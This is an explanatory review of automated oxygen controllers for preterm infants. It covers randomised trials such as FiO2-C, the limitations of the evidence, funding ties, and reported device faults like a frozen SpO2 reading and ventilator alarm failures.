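| OxyGenie algorithm, updated (2022) | 35 | 24 hours | 90–94% | 81% | 58% |
| PRICO (2024) | 39 | 24 hours | 90–95% | 74% | 51% |

Nurses did best in the two trials with a target of 88 to 96%, where they kept infants in range 69% of the time, leaving the controllers less room for improvement. The gain therefore depends on the manual arm as well as the device, so the table is not a sound basis for ranking devices. In six earlier trials of CLiO2, its time in range varied from 40% to 76%.

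### What could distort these results

Staff in these trials knew which kind of control each infant was receiving. A machine recorded the outcome, so nobody could skew the measurement, and Cochrane rates most of the trials at low risk of bias from this source. Knowing could still change how nurses work. For example, a nurse who knows that researchers are measuring manual control may watch the oximeter more closely than usual, which would make the controller's advantage look smaller than it is.

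Many of the units had long experience with the devices. All five TarOx units already used automated control and the ventilator in question. Their nurses presumably knew when to leave the controller alone, so a unit new to it might do worse. Experience could also exaggerate the controller's advantage if nurses who rarely adjust oxygen by hand have become worse at it, but that is speculation.

Some evidence comes from ordinary care. The neonatal unit at Leiden in the Netherlands made CLiO2 its standard treatment in 2015, and time in range was about 14 percentage points higher than in earlier patients, close to the pooled figure. Comparisons with past patients can mislead, because other aspects of care change too.

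Manufacturers or distributors funded six of the 18 trials in the Cochrane review. The ISRCTN registration of van Kaam's trial, *International Multicenter Study of Saturation Targeting by Automatic vs. Manual Adjustment*, lists the investigators and CareFusion, which made the AVEA ventilator, as funders. In the TarOx study, all the authors or their institutions had funding from Vyaire, the company behind the Fabian ventilator. A sponsor cannot easily alter a logged SpO2 trace, but it can influence a trial's choice of infants, target ranges and comparisons.

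The most serious limitation is probably how briefly the controllers were tested. Rocha (2026), in *Automated oxygen control in preterm infants*, notes that automated control lasted between 90 minutes and 24 hours in all but one of the trials that Cochrane reviewed. The infants' mean ages at enrolment ranged from 8 to 33 days. Infants may need extra oxygen for weeks, starting from birth, so most of these trials covered only a small part of that time.

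### The first days and weeks of life

The exception was *Automatic oxygen control for reducing extremes of oxygen saturation* (Nair, Loganathan and colleagues, 2023), a parallel-group trial, in which each infant had only one kind of control throughout. The investigators enrolled 44 infants in the first 72 hours of life and kept them in the trial for as long as an AVEA ventilator supported their breathing, a total of 398 infant-days.

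Their main outcome was time below 80% SpO2. The median was 0.1% under CLiO2 and 0.6% under manual control, a difference of about seven minutes a day. Episodes below 80% that lasted more than a minute fell from 2 a day to 0.3. But according to Kaltsogianni and colleagues, time in the target range did not differ significantly. They also point out that the trial covered only 40% of the time the infants spent on breathing support, because infants left the trial when they moved to another device. One of the authors worked for Vyaire, which sold the AVEA, although the paper declares no competing interests.

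With only 44 infants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate gain in time in range. The infants' age does not seem to explain the result, because a second trial led by Nair also started within 72 hours of birth and found a large gain. That trial tested Vapotherm's controller in 60 infants throughout their time on high-flow nasal oxygen. Infants were in range 81% of the time with automated control and 55% with manual control.

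The longest randomised test, by Schouten and colleagues (2024), applied CLiO2 for 28 days in infants born before 28 weeks. Kaltsogianni and colleagues report that time in range was 69% with CLiO2 and 48% with manual control, so the benefit seen in one-day trials can last for weeks. The trial stopped early, with 23 infants. In the first few days of life, infants under automated control spent more time below the range than those under manual control. As the infants got older, time below range fell in the automated group and rose in the manual group. The large target-range trials linked low saturation in extremely preterm infants to more deaths, so this finding deserves a bigger trial.

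A study of PRICO in 25 extremely preterm infants, which used matched patients instead of random assignment, also found that the effect changed with age. Among infants receiving extra oxygen, automated control added about 10 percentage points to time in range in each of the first two weeks, but the difference over all seven weeks was not significant. The study excluded infants who died, so the result may not apply to the sickest infants.

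Rocha also led a trial of PRICO in 89 infants during their first day of life. The median infant was in range for all 1,440 minutes with PRICO and for 1,406 minutes (98%) with manual control. The manual figure is much higher than the 50 to 70% typical of other trials, and the median infant in the manual group had only two episodes of hypoxaemia. Either these infants were unusually stable, or the trial recorded SpO2 too coarsely to catch short episodes. The result favours automated control, as in the other trials, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret.

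### Where the gain comes from

In the TarOx study, most of the improvement came from less time above range, which fell from 35% to 16%. Time below range fell only from 12% to 9%. This fits the habit described earlier of tolerating high readings, since a controller does not favor high readings over low ones. In van Kaam's trial, however, CLiO2 reduced time above range only for infants with the lower target.

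In *Frequency and duration of extreme hypoxemic and hyperoxemic episodes*, Bachman, Onland and colleagues (2022) timed every episode of oxygen saturation below 80% or above 98% in 58 infants from two crossover trials of CLiO2. About half of the infants came from van Kaam's trial. Under manual control, infants spent 3.8% of the time below 80%, or about 55 minutes a day, and 3.0% above 98%. Automated control cut these to 2.1% and 1.6%.

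Most of the episodes lasted less than 30 seconds under either kind of control, but episodes of a minute or more accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reduction in time at the extremes. Under manual control, the median infant had six episodes a day below 80% that lasted one to two minutes and two that lasted longer. Under CLiO2, the medians were one and zero. The percentages in the paper imply that episodes of a minute or more account for roughly 85% of the improvement below 80% but only about 40% of the improvement above 98%.

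This makes sense given the delays in the loop, because a 20-second dip is mostly over before any response could shorten it. Faster or steadier adjustment matters in long episodes, and a nurse busy with another infant will respond late to some of them.

The analysis covers only one device and one day of each kind of control, with a target centred on 90%, which is lower than guidelines now recommend. Bachman and colleagues also left out episodes of ten minutes or more because they assumed most happened during procedures. If nobody had noticed some of these episodes, the analysis would leave out the cases that matter most.

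Better control of SpO2 may not bring more oxygen to the organs. Rocha describes a crossover study of PRICO in 20 infants with frequent desaturations, which used near-infrared sensors to estimate oxygen levels in the brain and gut. Time in range rose from 50% to 66%, but oxygen levels in the brain and gut did not improve. Small trials of CLiO2 and SPO2C had similar results. The sensors may be too crude to detect a benefit from fewer brief highs and lows in SpO2, or the benefit may be small over 12 or 24 hours.

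### Do faster controllers do better?

Two trials have compared controllers that differ about sixfold in how often they can or do change the oxygen, and their results differ considerably.

Schwarz, Kidszun and colleagues (2020), in *Is faster better?*, compared the original version of CLAC, which could change FiO2 up to 20 times an hour, with a faster version that could change it up to 120 times. At two German units, 19 infants spent eight hours under each version and eight hours under manual control alone, in random order. Time in range was 68% with the faster version, 65% with the slower one and 58% with manual control. The trial tested whether the faster version was no more than 5 points worse than the slower one. It met that test, but the trial did not show that it was better. For the same comparison, Cochrane calculated a difference of 3 points, with an interval from −4 to 10, and rated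 the certainty as low.

In *Comparison of two devices for automated oxygen control in preterm infants*, Salverda, Cramer and colleagues (2021) studied 15 infants at Leiden for 24 hours on each device, OxyGenie and CLiO2, with a target oxygen saturation of 91 to 95%. OxyGenie changed the oxygen 1,155 times an hour and CLiO2 194 times.

| Share of time (median) | OxyGenie | CLiO2 |
|---|---|---|
| In range | 80.2% | 68.5% |
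| Above range, on extra oxygen | 6.3% | 15.9% |
| Below range | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| Below 80% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

OxyGenie kept infants in range for longer than CLiO2 did, mostly by avoiding high readings, but it allowed more time slightly below the range. The difference in time below 80% could be due to chance. These results may be partly because the controllers aim for different saturations. According to its patent, CLiO2 steers towards 94% when SpO2 is in range, and the median SpO2 was 94% under CLiO2 and 93% under OxyGenie. Long episodes both above and below the range were rarer with OxyGenie. The median number of episodes above 95% lasting at least a minute was 14.6 per six hours with CLiO2 and 0.8 with OxyGenie. A unit more worried about low oxygen than high could still reasonably consider CLiO2's extra time at 96 to 98% less of a problem than OxyGenie's extra time slightly below the range.

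Salverda and colleagues planned to enrol 50 infants but stopped after a year with 15. The unit had just replaced its AVEA ventilators with SLE ventilators, and the investigators thought staff could stay competent on both for a year at most. Because the trial stopped for slow recruitment and not for a striking early result, its small sample is more of a concern than its early stop. The ventilators differed in more than their algorithms, including in the oximeter's averaging time, so the trial compares whole machines. SLE funded the work through an unrestricted grant and had no role in the design or analysis. Two co-authors, Gale and Dargaville, invented OxyGenie's algorithm.

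The size of each change, the controller's target and how it handles an infant's baseline oxygen need probably matter at least as much as the number of changes per hour. If the number of changes mattered most, the fast version of CLAC should have gained more than 3 points.

### The algorithm or constant attention?

Unlike a busy nurse, a controller adjusts oxygen by a particular formula and monitors the infant continuously. If most of the benefit comes from continuous monitoring, a hospital could in principle get the same result by hiring more nurses.

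Some studies compare the controller with what Cochrane calls enhanced manual control. Rocha explains that a dedicated research nurse or assistant adjusts the oxygen in these studies, which is more than routine care provides. Cochrane found three such studies and could pool two, with 19 infants in total. Infants spent 7.28 percentage points more time in range under automated control, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.63 to 16.19, and the certainty of the evidence was low.

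The interval is too wide to show that an attentive person does as well as the software. At one end, the dedicated person does slightly better than the controller. At the other, the controller leads by more than its average lead over routine care, which would mean that the extra attention achieved nothing. If the central estimates were exactly right, attention and the algorithm would each account for about half of the 13.5-point gain. That split is shaky because it relies on subtracting one average from another, and the two come from different infants in different trials.

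One early trial tested all three arrangements in the same infants. Urschitz, Horn and colleagues (2004), in *Automatic Control of the Inspired Oxygen Fraction in Preterm Infants*, studied 12 infants who were receiving pressure support through the nose. Median time in range was 81.7% with routine manual control, 91.0% with a person who did nothing else, and 90.5% with the controller. (This may be one of the studies that Cochrane counted, so the two results are not necessarily independent.)

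Taken at face value, the dedicated person achieved the same improvement as the controller. However, the target range of 87 to 96% was so wide that both may have been close to the best possible result, and a narrower range might have shown a difference between them. The worst result for any infant was 41.4% with the dedicated person and 59.0% with the controller. Software may therefore help more with very unstable infants, but each of these figures comes from a single infant.

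Some of the other evidence also suggests that the controllers' advantage comes from attention. The slow version of CLAC made at most one change every three minutes, which a dedicated person could match, yet it achieved 7 of the 10 points that the fast version gained over manual control. Most of CLiO2's benefit at the extremes came from episodes long enough for a person to step in. The single unit described earlier, which trained its nurses and gave them a written guideline, reported gains similar to those from automation.

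Constant attention cannot explain the whole gain over routine care, because OxyGenie and CLiO2 both monitor the infant continuously, yet their results differed by nearly 12 points at Leiden. The ventilators may explain some of that gap, but the algorithms probably account for much of it. Most likely, constant attention provides a large part of the gain over routine care and a good algorithm adds to it.

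A working unit can rarely dedicate a person to one infant's oxygen control. The research nurses in these studies kept up their attention for hours, but a preterm infant may need it day and night for weeks. When a controller fails or someone switches it off, the infant goes back to routine manual control by a nurse who has other infants to look after. How much worse the infant's oxygen control then becomes depends on local staffing, which is why Cochrane asks future trials to describe staffing levels clearly, especially in the manual arm. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a 20-point gain is due to a very good controller or a very overstretched unit.

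## Do infants under automated control survive in better health?

The best evidence so far shows no clear improvement. In the only large randomised trial, rates of death and serious disease were almost the same with automated control as without it. But the trial enrolled fewer than half the planned number of infants, so it could have missed a worthwhile benefit or a modest harm.

### The FiO2-C trial

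*Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the FiO2-C trial. Between July 2018 and October 2023, 32 neonatal intensive care units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK enrolled 1,082 infants born at 23 to 27 weeks. The investigators randomly assigned 539 infants to automated control in addition to routine manual control, and 543 to manual control alone. The German research ministry funded the trial.

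Most earlier trials of these controllers lasted a day or less. In this one, treatment began within 48 hours of birth and could continue until 36 weeks' postmenstrual age. In the protocol, Maiwald and colleagues expected it to last 56 to 91 days, depending on how early the infant was born. Each unit used its own target range, which had to lie between 87 and 95% and be the same for both groups. Units were supposed to use the same type of ventilator for both groups, with the automatic function switched off for infants under manual control. Staff and parents knew each infant's group, but the specialists who examined the infants' eyes did not.

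The main outcome was any of four events: death, NEC (the bowel disease) or BPD (the lung disease) by 36 weeks, or severe ROP (the eye disease) by 44 weeks. An infant with more than one of these was counted once. The differences in the table were calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Outcome | Automated plus manual | Manual alone | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 206 of 534 (38.6%) | 222 of 538 (41.3%) | −2.7 |
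| Death | 48 of 536 (9.0%) | 50 of 541 (9.2%) | −0.3 |
| NEC | 27 of 538 (5.0%) | 36 of 542 (6.6%) | −1.6 |
| BPD | 104 of 486 (21.4%) | 110 of 485 (22.7%) | −1.3 |
| Severe ROP | 86 of 491 (17.5%) | 95 of 496 (19.2%) | −1.6 |

All four events were slightly less common under automated control. This is weak evidence of a benefit because the differences are small, and infants often have more than one of these conditions, so chance could easily shift all four rates in the same direction. A score for the severity of eye disease, which can detect smaller differences than a yes-or-no diagnosis, was also similar in the two groups.

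### What the result leaves open

Franz and colleagues report a main result of an adjusted odds ratio of 0.90, with a 97.5% interval of 0.65 to 1.24. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. With manual control alone, 41.3% of infants had a bad outcome, so the odds were 0.413 ÷ 0.587, or about 0.70. Multiplying by 0.65 gives odds of 0.46, which is a rate of 31%. Multiplying by 1.24 gives odds of 0.87, or 47%. The result is therefore compatible with a range from 10 fewer bad outcomes per 100 infants to 5 more.

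The interval is wider than the usual 95% interval because the trial has two main outcomes, the second being death or disability at two years. Testing two outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, so the investigators held each to a stricter standard. A 95% interval would run from roughly 0.68 to 1.19, or from 9 fewer bad outcomes per 100 infants to 4 more.

The interval would have been narrower if the trial had reached its planned size. Maiwald and colleagues planned to enrol 2,340 infants from about 75 units, at 65 a month for three years, but the trial enrolled about 17 a month for more than five years. In *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial*, König, Stauch and colleagues (2024) say enrolment was slow because many interested units did not have enough ventilators with the automatic function. In summer 2023 the trial's data monitoring committee recommended stopping. The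 investigators had made no interim comparison of the main outcome, so stopping early should not have exaggerated the effect.

The trial's planned size was based on a hopeful guess. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that automated control would reduce severe hypoxaemia and hyperoxaemia by 25 to 50%, and that 25 to 50% of bad outcomes were linked to such episodes. Multiplying the two ranges gives a 6 to 25% reduction in bad outcomes. They chose 12.5%, which would lower the share of infants with bad outcomes from 50% to 44%. The reduction in the trial was 6.5%, which is near the bottom of the 6 to 25% range and could have been due to chance.

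Before the trial closed, König and colleagues calculated that with 1,000 infants it would have only a 38% chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. Bad outcomes were rarer than expected, which lowered that chance further. A 12.5% relative reduction from the actual rate would be about 5 percentage points, which is well inside the interval, so the trial has not ruled out the benefit its investigators hoped for.

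Even with the full 2,340 infants, the trial would have had only about a one in four chance, by the standard formula, of detecting a true benefit as small as the 2.7-point difference in the table. Raising that chance to 80% would require more than 10,000 infants, or about two-fifths of all the infants born before 28 weeks in Europe in a year.

### Does the choice of controller matter?

LMU Klinikum, one of the participating hospitals, has drawn a more optimistic conclusion. Its press release, *Automated ventilation systems in neonatology* (2026), is subtitled "Study shows clear benefits at second glance". Andreas Flemmer, the hospital's head of neonatology and one of the trial's authors, explains there that the participating hospitals used three different ventilators. He says the one on his wards, which he does not name, significantly reduced dangerous lung complications, by 35%.

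The claim deserves some weight because the investigators randomly assigned infants within each hospital, so comparing automated with manual control on a single ventilator is fair in principle. They also planned in advance to analyse the results by ventilator type. But three ventilators and four components of the main outcome give twelve comparisons, any of which could stand out by chance, and the analysis plan does not correct for this. The overall result also casts some doubt on the claim. If a third of the infants were on the successful ventilator, BPD must have been about 2 points more common under automated than manual control on the other two. That is possible, but chance could also have produced a good result on one ventilator and bad results on the others.

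Two other pieces of evidence suggest that automated control might help the lungs. Kaltsogianni and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 69 ventilated preterm infants in which those under automated control spent less time on the ventilator and on extra oxygen, and fewer developed BPD. There was little difference in BPD in FiO2-C, which was more than 15 times as large, so its result should count for more. At Leiden, Salverda and colleagues compared different controllers, concluded that the choice of controller may be associated with infants' outcomes, and called for a large randomised trial.

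They also suggested that the usual definition of BPD may not suit infants under automated control, because it depends partly on whether an infant is still on extra oxygen at 36 weeks. A nurse might leave a fairly stable infant in room air, while a controller keeps adding a little oxygen for brief dips in saturation, so the infant under automated control could be more likely to be diagnosed with BPD. FiO2-C partly addressed this by testing whether infants on less than 30% oxygen could manage with less.

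A trial that began in June 2026 will also measure BPD. Its registry entry, reproduced in Tundra Space's *Randomised Controlled Trial of Closed-loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants*, gives a planned enrolment of 76 infants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect on the disease.

### Before and after at Leiden

Leiden switched to automated control in 2015. *The effect of automated oxygen control on clinical outcomes in preterm infants* (Salverda, Oldenburger and colleagues, 2021) compared the health of 293 infants born before the switch with that of 295 born after it, all at 24 to 29 weeks. The last row of the table comes from a follow-up of the same children, *Automated oxygen control for very preterm infants and neurodevelopmental outcome* (Salverda, Oldenburger and colleagues, 2023).

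| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death up to one month past the due date | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| NEC | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Laser treatment for ROP | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Severe BPD | 14.0% | 18.6% |
| Blood-culture-proven or other culture-proven infection | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average days on a ventilator through a breathing tube | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Average days on extra oxygen | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Death or severe impairment by two years | 17.9% | 24.0% |

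Only the differences in infection, ventilator days and oxygen days were statistically significant. They are hard to attribute to the controller because the unit changed other things at about the same time. In November 2014 it raised the lower limit of its target range from 85% to 90%, which by itself would tend to increase days on oxygen. It also began giving more infants surfactant, a substance that helps keep the lungs open, by a method that avoids a breathing tube. That could account for much of the fall in ventilator days, although Salverda and colleagues think steadier oxygen levels may have contributed.

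Missing data exaggerate the apparent worsening in the two-year figures. The researchers knew about nearly every death, but could classify severe impairment in only 77% of survivors from before the change and 63% from after it. Leaving out the other survivors makes deaths a larger share of the total, especially in the later group. If the missing children had the same rate of severe impairment as those assessed, the figures would be about 15% and 19%. Even the original difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Children in the later group had fewer hospital readmissions, for which Salverda and colleagues have no explanation.

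The Leiden results, like those of FiO2-C, show no obvious change in survival, but they are much weaker evidence. The researchers did not record how long each infant spent under automated control. Some infants may have spent very little time under it, because local policy was to switch the controller off once an infant's SpO2 had stayed above 98% in room air for half an hour.

### Why might better oxygen control not improve health?

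A symposium programme from GNPI (2026), the German society for neonatal and paediatric intensive care, includes a talk by Christoph Schwarz of Heidelberg on why automatic oxygen control does not benefit the children. Little commentary on the trial seems to have been published so far.

A trial with too little statistical power can miss a small benefit. One likely reason the benefit is small is that the two groups' oxygen levels did not differ enough. Even the five target-range trials, whose two groups had saturations 2.8 points apart, found no significant difference in death or disability. In FiO2-C, both groups had the same target, and the controller could only keep infants within it more consistently. Expecting this to prevent 6 bad outcomes per 100 infants was optimistic, although FiO2-C and the target-range trials measured different outcomes.

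The manual group may also have had better care than usual. The protocol called for training all staff in careful manual adjustment, possibly with a written procedure. This training would benefit both groups, but it would leave less room for automated control to improve on manual control. König and colleagues planned to check whether the effect of automated control depended on the quality of a unit's routine care.

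At Leiden, CLiO2 increased time in the target range mainly by reducing time above it. Time below the range rose by 6 percentage points, mostly at saturations of 85 to 90%, and time below 80% hardly changed. If the deepest and longest dips cause most of the harm, the controller did little to reduce it. Other studies found that controllers did reduce time below 80%, so this limitation may not apply to every device.

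The benefit may also fade as infants get older. In the matched comparison described earlier, *Continuous Application of Closed-Loop FiO2-Control in Extremely Preterm Infants* by Dijkman, Delbressine and colleagues, PRICO improved time in range over the first two weeks but not significantly over seven weeks. Maiwald and colleagues point to evidence that dips in oxygen saturation after the fourth week are more strongly linked to poor long-term outcomes than earlier ones. But in the 28-day trial of CLiO2 by Schouten and colleagues, the controller did better at preventing low saturations as the infants grew older.

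Oxygen is also only one cause of these diseases. Infection, ventilator injury and immaturity contribute too, and a controller doesn't affect them. Unstable oxygen levels may be partly a sign of bad lungs rather than a cause, and Salverda and colleagues suggest that the instability may play only a minor role in how children develop. If so, either fewer bad outcomes were linked to oxygen levels than the assumed quarter to a half, or the link was not mainly causal.

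Time in range may be a poor measure of how much oxygen an infant's organs receive. It counts an SpO2 of 89% the same as one of 70%, and ten short dips the same as one long dip of the same total duration. *Towards standardized and clinically relevant definitions of hypoxemia and hyperoxemia*, a systematic review, found no standard way to measure the burden of low and high oxygen, which makes it hard to identify the episodes that matter. Maiwald and colleagues raised the possibility that a controller could make swings in SpO2 smaller but more frequent, with unknown consequences.

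Another large trial tested treatment guided by sensors that estimate oxygen levels in the brain, used for the first 72 hours after birth. According to *Cerebral Oximetry in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2026), this approach has not been shown to reduce death or severe brain injury at 36 weeks. A cruder measure taken at the hand or foot therefore seems unlikely to be a reliable guide to survival.

The most plausible explanation is a combination of these, in which the controllers modestly improved something that causes only part of the disease. FiO2-C cannot distinguish a small benefit from none.

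### Is automated control safe enough to use just to save work?

Franz and colleagues conclude that long-term use of automated control to reduce caregivers' workload "might be considered safe". They base this on similar numbers of serious adverse events (197 with automated control and 192 without), similar causes of death and similar ages at death. They also report four serious software incidents, none of which caused apparent harm, and recommend testing the algorithms before routine use.

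FiO2-C provides far better safety evidence than the short trials could, because it covers hundreds of very fragile infants for weeks. But it was a superiority trial, designed to show that automated control was better. A non-inferiority trial is the natural design if the aim is to save work without harming infants. In such a trial, investigators decide in advance how much worse the outcome could be before the saved work would no longer justify it, then enrol enough infants to rule out a harm that large. FiO2-C set no such limit, and its failure to find a difference does not show that there is none.

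How reassuring the result is depends on how large an increase in bad outcomes one would accept. The 95% interval for the main outcome extends to about 4 more bad outcomes per 100 infants, so the trial would have met a limit of 5 but not one of 3. For deaths alone, a simple calculation from the trial's counts gives a 95% interval from 3.7 fewer per 100 infants to 3.1 more. FiO2-C therefore cannot rule out an increase in deaths as large as the 2.8 per 100 that led guidelines to advise against the lower target range, although its best estimate is very slightly fewer deaths under automated control.

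Incomplete use of the controller would also make the groups look more alike. This makes a false finding of benefit less likely, but it can hide harm when the trial is used to argue for safety. König and colleagues therefore planned a second analysis that excluded infants who had automated control for less than 80% of the scheduled time.

Rare faults are even harder to rule out. If a particular kind of harm affects none of 539 infants, its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 180. At that rate, a unit that treats 100 such infants a year might see a case about every two years.

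The safety result also applies to the controller and the nurse together, since staff could still adjust the oxygen by hand. Flemmer expects the technology to relieve nurses of readjusting the oxygen every time an alarm sounds. The trial reasonably supports that use with the nurse still nearby, but it does not show that a unit could safely assign each nurse more infants.

### The two-year results

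The trial's second main outcome is death or impairment at two years of age, counted from the due date. Impairment includes problems with movement, thinking, language, sight or hearing. A benefit is arguably most likely to appear in this outcome, because the Canadian Oxygen Trial linked long dips in SpO2 to later death and disability.

The investigators originally planned to test the two-year outcome formally only if the 36-week outcome showed a benefit. In 2023, before analysing any outcomes, they changed the plan so that the two-year outcome will be tested regardless, at the stricter threshold of p < 0.025. König and colleagues calculated that the comparison would have 80% power if at least 60% of the infants had a usable assessment. They appear to have assumed that automated control reduces death or impairment by a quarter, a much larger effect than the one at 36 weeks.

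Follow-up may be a weak point of the trial, as it was at Leiden. Hospitals temporarily banned outpatient visits during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2021 the investigators added a parent questionnaire to supplement in-person tests. The last infants enrolled should have reached the age for assessment in early 2026. DataLookout's copy of the registry entry, *Effects of Closed-loop Automatic Control of FiO2 in Extremely Preterm Infants*, still lists the trial as active but not recruiting, and the investigators do not appear to have published the two-year results.

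## What failures have been reported, and who noticed them?

The main public evidence of what goes wrong with neonatal ventilators in everyday use comes from regulators' alerts, recall records and field safety notices, which are manufacturers' letters to users about a device fault and its correction. One notice describes a controller that raised an infant's oxygen because of a false reading. Most of the others concern the gas mixture, the alarms and other things that every ventilated infant depends on, with or without automated control.

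### A frozen reading on the Sophie

*Important Safety Notice* (2019) describes the clearest case of a controller going wrong. It comes from Fritz Stephan, the German company that makes the Sophie ventilator, whose oxygen controller is called SPO2C. A separate bedside monitor, the Masimo Radical-7, measured the infant's SpO2 and pulse and sent both values to the ventilator through a cable. In one case, both values stayed the same for longer than is clinically plausible. The SpO2 value was low, so the controller raised the oxygen step by step until it reached the FiO2 limit set for it.

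SPO2C should fall back on its preset backup FiO2 after a sensor or communication error. Fritz Stephan does not explain why this did not happen, but the later correction makes the reason fairly clear. A detached sensor usually produces an error signal, and an unplugged cable produces no data. In this case, a believable number presumably kept arriving on time, and the software did not check whether the number ever changed. It therefore treated the low reading as valid and added oxygen, which is the correct response to a valid low reading.

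The notice does not specify where the values froze, which determines what a nurse would have seen. If the monitor itself froze, both screens would have shown the same low SpO2 while FiO2 climbed, just as they would if the infant's lungs were getting worse. The clues would have been subtle: numbers that never fluctuated, an SpO2 that did not respond at all to extra oxygen, and a pulse rate that did not match the heart rate from the chest electrodes. If only the data link froze, the monitor would have kept showing the true SpO2, which would probably have risen with the oxygen. The two screens would then have disagreed, and the monitor's high-SpO2 alarm might have sounded if staff had set its limit properly.

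The ventilator may also have shown signs of the fault. Schiller India's *SOPHIE Brochure* (2026) describes a trend view of recorded values, where a frozen signal would appear as a perfectly flat line. It also lists alarms named "Base FiO2 high" and "FiO2Limit". The 2019 notice does not state whether either alarm existed at the time or sounded in this case.

Fritz Stephan's permanent correction was new software that detects implausibly long periods in which the pulse and SpO2 values do not change. It then indicates a communication error and sets the oxygen to the backup FiO2. Checking the pulse as well as SpO2 makes sense because monitors usually show SpO2 in whole per cent, so a stable infant's reading can stay at 95% for a while, whereas the pulse rate rarely stays the same for long.

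The notice does not give the length of the period. If it is too short, the ventilator will switch to the backup level when nothing is wrong, but if it is too long, the infant will get the wrong oxygen until the switch. The notice also omits SPO2C's own gains, but the effect can be roughly estimated with the plain PID formula and illustrative gains from the earlier worked example. With a target of 93%, a reading stuck at 87% would add 10.5 points of oxygen after one minute and 28.5 after five, reaching a ceiling of 40 extra points in about seven and a half minutes. The test also cannot detect a reading that is wrong but still moves, such as one from a loose sensor.

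Until the new software was in place, Fritz Stephan told users to set the Radical-7 to an averaging time of 8 seconds, without explaining why, and to use the FiO2 limit if necessary. The limit is the only safeguard that clearly worked in this case, because the controller stopped there. Its value determined how much unneeded oxygen the infant could receive. But if the limit is low, an infant who does need more oxygen has to wait for a nurse.

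A reading could also freeze at a normal value, which would be harder to notice. The controller would leave the oxygen roughly where it was, and no SpO2 alarm would sound even if the infant had stopped breathing. A frozen reading would also mislead a nurse adjusting oxygen by hand. GE Healthcare's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* warns that one of its monitoring modules, which uses Masimo's oximetry technology, can show a frozen SpO2 value if it runs for more than two years without being completely powered down. GE says this could lead to missed alarms and delayed treatment. Its interim remedy was to disconnect the module once a year and take out the battery for about 10 seconds. There is no evidence that the two faults had the same cause.

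### Four software incidents in the FiO2-C trial

The four serious software incidents in the FiO2-C trial caused no apparent harm, so "serious" presumably refers to what the faults could have done. The abstract of *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* does not describe what failed or who noticed, and the incidents could have involved any of the trial's three ventilators. The abstract also does not link any of them to the frozen reading, although the timing could fit, since Fritz Stephan sent its notice about a year after the trial began.

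If all four incidents happened under automated control, the rate was one for every 135 infants in that group. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 50 to one in 500. This estimate is still more informative than a safety notice, because the investigators knew how many infants they had assigned to the controller. At one in 135, a unit treating 100 such infants a year would have an incident roughly every 16 months.

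Some of the testing that the investigators recommend before routine use can be done without an infant. An engineer could connect a controller to a simulated oximeter, freeze or interrupt the signal, and see what the controller does with the oxygen.

### Faults in the gas mixture

When a ventilator's gas blender is faulty, the infant breathes a different oxygen concentration from the one set. A controller could then work correctly and still give the wrong amount of oxygen.

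SLE (2019) found a fault of this kind in its SLE6000 ventilator while investigating a reported incident. The fault could occur if someone disconnected and reconnected the air supply while the oxygen setting was 100%, or did so at 21% and then changed the setting to 100%. Settings from 22% to 99% were unaffected. The ventilator measures its own oxygen concentration and sounds an alarm if the measurement differs from the setting by more than 5%. But SLE warned that the oxygen delivered could sometimes differ from both the setting and the measurement, so staff could not fully rely on that alarm. The fault could be life-threatening for an infant who needs pure oxygen.

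OxyGenie, the SLE6000's oxygen controller, was probably not involved, because the fault affected software up to version 1.0.47 and SLE's *OxyGenie User Guide* covers version 2.0.40 onwards. SLE corrected the fault with a software upgrade.

A software error in the gas-mixing function can also make the EVE NEO and related ventilators deliver less oxygen than staff have set, according to Fritz Stephan's *Important safety information for ventilators of the EVE family and Oxylog 600* (2026). The error affected patients who were breathing for themselves on continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), and none came to harm. The shortfall varies between ventilators because their calibration differs, so staff cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment. Fritz Stephan allowed hospitals to keep using the ventilators while it prepared new software, provided that staff set suitable alarm limits for FiO2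 and connected every patient to a saturation monitor. The notice does not mention automated oxygen control.

In 2020 GE recalled some Giraffe incubators made before 2012 because of a problem with their optional servo oxygen module, which automatically regulates the oxygen in the incubator's air using an oxygen sensor instead of the infant's SpO2. The FDA, the US device regulator, recorded that the oxygen level could differ from the displayed level and gave device design as the cause. If the incubator had one type of sensor, the hospital had to disable the module or stop using the incubator. In this case the automatic system does seem to have been at fault, although it is much simpler than the controllers on ventilators.

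Manual equipment can go wrong in the same way. In May 2026 GE warned hospitals about the air-oxygen blender on some of its infant resuscitation systems. Staff set the blender with a knob whose shaft can come loose, and the infant may then receive more or less oxygen than intended. The fault does not involve software or automated control. FDA's *Infant Resuscitation System Correction* puts the recall in Class I, the most serious category, although GE had reported no serious injuries or deaths by 20 May. The British Association of Perinatal Medicine (BAPM) told units to take affected devices out of use immediately or, if they had no choice but to use one, to check the oxygen frequently with an independent analyser.

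### Faults in the alarms

The fabian ventilators, which include the one that runs the PRICO controller, have a long history of alarm faults. The UK device regulator, the MHRA, warned in its alert *Fabian +nCPAP evolution, Fabian Therapy evolution and Fabian HFO* (2018) that an alarm might appear on the screen without a sound, or sound without a message to explain it. On two of the three models, certain alarm settings could also prevent any alarm when the breathing circuit came loose. The MHRA listed death as a possible result of both faults.

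Three years later, Acutronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021) covered six software faults in the same family. One let users switch off all the alarms while the ventilator was supporting an infant. Acutronic had intended this function for servicing and demonstrations. When it was on, the screen showed a crossed-out alarm symbol, but no alarm would sound.

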